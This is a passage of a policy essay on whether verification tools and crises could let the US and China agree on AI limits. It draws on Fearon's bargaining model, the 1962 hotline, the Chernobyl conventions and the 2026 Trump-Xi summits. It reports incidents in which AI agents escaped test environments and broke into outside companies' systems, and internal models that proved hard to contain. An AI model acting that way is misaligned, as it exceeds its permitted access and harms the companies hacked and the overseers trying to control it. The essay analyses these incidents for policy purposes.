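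Fearon thinks long standoffs can survive even when the parties could split the difference, because each government knows its own fear of the race and can only guess at its rival's. Any government can claim to be unworried, but continuing to race for another year is more convincing because it means accepting the dangers of the race. A government that is less afraid can wait longer and tends to get its way. Even a frightened government has a reason to hold out for a while, so as not to look desperate.

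Past negotiations offer some support for this. Fearon argues that once satellites made it possible to verify SALT I, the main obstacles were the number and location of missile-defence sites and which missiles would count towards the limits. Similarly, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. Fearon admits that such cases can mislead, because governments rarely begin serious talks when they think monitoring is hopeless. A historian who studies only serious talks will therefore find that monitoring was seldom the problem.

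When monitoring looks hopeless, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to make it work, sign vague statements, or not talk at all. American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026 fits this description fairly well, with its channel for incidents and general promise about human control. This is some evidence that the lack of verification is holding back real bargaining, but two governments that didn't want limits would behave in much the same way.

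If Fearon is right, verification moves the two powers from talks that can't succeed to talks that can but may be slow. That is still an improvement unless the race is decided before they reach a deal. Under his model, states should settle sooner when the gains from a deal will be short-lived, because they have less to win by holding out. An AI pause whose response window shrinks as chips accumulate is closer to that case than a border treaty is, and a three-month interim deal is closer still. But the two governments would have to believe that the interim deal was temporary. If they expected to keep renewing it, as the powers did with Iran, they would have reason to argue over its terms as if they were permanent.

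## Whether a crisis opens the way to a deal

Governments holding out for better terms may stop if something frightens them. Advocates of building verification early rely heavily on this. They predict that a shock will make leaders want restraint within weeks, and that a lack of verification tools will then be the obstacle. They could easily be right about the effect of a shock but wrong about the obstacle.

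### October 1962 and April 1986

The Cuban missile crisis lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962 and brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. At its height, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They signed the partial test ban on 5 August, and the line was working by 30 August.

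Neither the hotline nor the test ban needed much new verification. Operators checked the hotline by sending a test message every hour, and the test ban left out underground explosions, which would have required inspectors. So the crisis produced only a limit that both sides could already check. This gives some support to the case for building verification early, although Moscow had been rejecting the same limit since 1959.

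As part of the settlement of the crisis, Khrushchev agreed that UN inspectors could confirm the removal of the missiles, but Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to let them in. Instead, American aircraft photographed the empty sites, and Soviet crews uncovered the 42 missiles on their ships' decks so that the Americans could count them. This was enough for Kennedy to lift the naval blockade. But he had made his promise not to invade Cuba conditional on UN inspection, and Washington never turned it into a formal guarantee. The improvised checks also missed about a hundred nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons, which American intelligence didn't know were in Cuba. Moscow removed them on its own initiative.

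The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That summer, experts at the IAEA drafted two conventions in about four weeks, and governments adopted both on 26 September. One requires states to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can ask for help. The drafters could build on guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

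The conventions created no inspectorate. A state would have trouble hiding a large accident, since its neighbours' instruments would pick up the fallout. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, and even that relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

These two cases are famous partly because agreements followed. After the Fukushima reactor accident in March 2011, Switzerland proposed stricter binding rules for nuclear plants, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

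The openings after Cuba and Chernobyl lasted longer than the few weeks of frantic decisions that the Scramble predicts. Five to ten months would be enough to set up an inspectorate like the INF Treaty's, which took just over five months, but not to finish Plan A's monitoring equipment, which would take one to two years. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963 and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, so both leaders who had shared the fright of 1962 were gone long before the two powers first limited their missiles in 1972.

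### Fear as a substitute for detection

Frightened governments can also manage with weaker verification. In the 100-point illustration, no deal holds unless *q*, the chance of timely detection, is at least 0.69. Suppose a shock convinces both sides that racing and breaking out are each worth 10 points less than they had thought. The race is then worth 35 to the leader and 20 to the follower, and an uncaught breakout is worth 75 and 60. The minimum *q* falls to 0.44. If satellites and spies already give a *q* of 0.5, any deal that leaves the leader with 55 to 60 points will hold without new verification tools.

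If the fear fades after a year, the threshold returns to 0.69 and both sides would gain by cheating. Better monitoring that became available during that year could preserve the deal. Verification tools may therefore matter more for making a crisis deal last beyond the crisis than for getting it signed.

### From Beijing to Washington

The year 2026 offers a partial test, with three meetings between Trump and Xi and a shock between the first two. In May the two presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but doesn't mention AI.

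The shock came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked outside companies. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, but Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

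The incidents alarmed many people who build these systems, as the July letter showed, but affected the two presidents much less. By the September summit, both had rebuffed calls from the American tech sector to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The danger was also less evenly shared than in 1962. All four companies were American, so Washington could respond at home without asking China for anything, and Beijing could treat the break-ins as a reason for Washington to control its own laboratories, as China's state broadcaster was already demanding.

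On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported. At the summit in Washington later that week, the two governments approved a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News.

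The United States and China used different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text an "AI Dialogue", although the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's new term. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

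The incident channel followed OpenAI's disclosure by about two months, a shorter delay than for either the hotline or the Chernobyl conventions. The break-ins may have helped, although the presidents had already agreed to hold talks. But the channel was much less complete than those earlier agreements. The hotline agreement had an annex that specified the equipment and the cable's route. The 1986 convention on notification lists what a state must report and requires contact points available at all hours. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that as late as 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

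### The talks due in November

A commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave a Chinese view of what the November talks should cover. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested three aims:

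- The two sides would agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour means that people have seriously lost control of a model.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report.
- They would place AI in a broader framework in which China took a full part and more countries had a say.

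The list includes neither a limit on development nor verification, although the second aim would need some verification. Nobody can penalise a failure to report an incident until somebody finds out about the incident. Radiation crosses borders, so other countries can detect a nuclear accident. The victims of an escaped AI model may also notice it, but a model that misbehaves inside a company's own network leaves nothing for a foreign government to detect.

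There is no public sign that the November talks took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit after his return and mentions no separate session on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it, but if so, they don't seem to have published any results. The governments may also count the presidents' own conversation as the talks, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

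Trade talks were slow to start as well, even though both governments were keen to discuss trade. In May the presidents had also created a Board of Trade, but it first met six months later, by video, on 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's working group on agriculture had still not met by the time of the Shenzhen summit.

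Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November and discussed trade, farm exports, Iran and oil shipments as well as AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither account mentions any discussion of a pause, a cap or a duty to declare training runs.

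They did agree to keep humans involved in major military decisions, a promise that would be extremely hard to check. Instruments that count chips or recognise training runs can't show whether an officer really decided to launch an attack. Leaders will evidently make some promises without verification, at least when they give up little by doing so.

### What officials gave as their reasons

No official quoted in these accounts blamed the lack of verification for the absence of limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen summit he said of strong regulation, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Bessent had said in September that China would not pause, which is a claim about China's intentions rather than about verification.

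This is only weak evidence that verification tools don't matter. A government has no reason to complain that it can't check a limit until somebody proposes one, and if Fearon is right, governments that think monitoring is hopeless may never propose one. Bessent may also have meant that China would agree to pause and then cheat, in which case better monitoring would answer at least part of his objection. Trump's reason is harder to answer, because reliable monitoring doesn't help a president who wants to stay ahead and thinks a limit would prevent that.

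| Step in 2026 | What ready tools could have changed | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Officials could have begun by testing instruments together | A limit to check |
| July and August, after the break-ins | Company employees could have asked for a specific limit and shown how to enforce it | Leaders who wanted one |
| September, Washington | With access to company logs, inspectors could have looked for unreported incidents | Rules on what to report |
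| November, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" could have meant something that both sides knew how to check | An agreed definition of danger, and officials who had prepared the choice |

The best opportunity was probably in Shenzhen. The two presidents both said they wanted some minimum, but they had nothing specific to approve in their hour together. If their officials had brought three or four possible limits, each with a tested way to check it, the presidents might have given "minimum" a specific meaning. But preparing that list would have been the job of the dialogue, and engineers can't do it alone. 玉渊谭天 makes the same point about definitions, arguing that the two sides can't coordinate at all if they disagree about what a major risk is.

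Governments can reach an agreement while leaving some of its terms vague, as they did after Chernobyl. The 1986 convention applies to releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, but it sets no numerical threshold. A vague threshold is tolerable for a duty to warn, because a government that is unsure can send the warning anyway. It would be much more dangerous in an AI pause, where each side would have to decide whether the other had broken the deal and whether to start racing again.

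In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests a more manageable subject for the next talks: what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments could probably agree on some tests. But such rules would not cover models that companies keep for their own use, and those may matter most in a race to automate research.

### Who would negotiate

The two governments have not settled which of their officials should handle AI. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the United States sent technical experts in a delegation led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this mismatch as a problem. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialised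 way to manage risk, while Beijing saw them more as part of stabilising the whole relationship.

In 2026 the subject moved to the officials who handle trade. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met before the September summit, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI. One advantage for a restraint deal is that these officials already bargain over tariffs, so they can offer concessions on one issue in exchange for limits on another. But they have little reason to know what a network tap or a training run is.

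The Treasury leads the talks on the American side, but the most obvious concession, easing the chip controls, is up to the Commerce Department. Commerce tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over these restrictions, though he later played down their differences. CAISI, which has the expertise in testing AI, is also part of the Commerce Department. In an emergency, Trump could order the two departments to work together, but their officials would still be settling their own disagreements during the weeks meant for negotiating with China.

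In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular contact takes little effort and requires no agreement on who should win the race. However ready the verification tools were, officials would save time if they already knew their counterparts, had argued over definitions and had a draft agreement to work from. The IAEA's guidelines saved time in much the same way in 1986.

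### A danger that only insiders can see

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their first chance to respond together.

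The 2026 evidence so far counts against the prediction that any alarming incident will make leaders want restraint, but it can't rule out that a worse incident would. Supporters can always say that an incident that changed nothing was too small, so they should say in advance roughly how large an incident has to be.

The reports from inside the companies also suggest that verification could be useful before anybody wants a deal. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and in 1986 Swedish instruments detected radiation from the Chernobyl disaster before Moscow had announced it. By contrast, the evidence that an AI model is proving hard to control is in private test records. Chinese leaders who heard about it from American companies could reasonably suspect a trick to slow them down, and American leaders would have the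 same doubts about a Chinese warning. Inspectors trusted by both governments could confirm that the danger was real, which might help create the political will that was missing in 2026.
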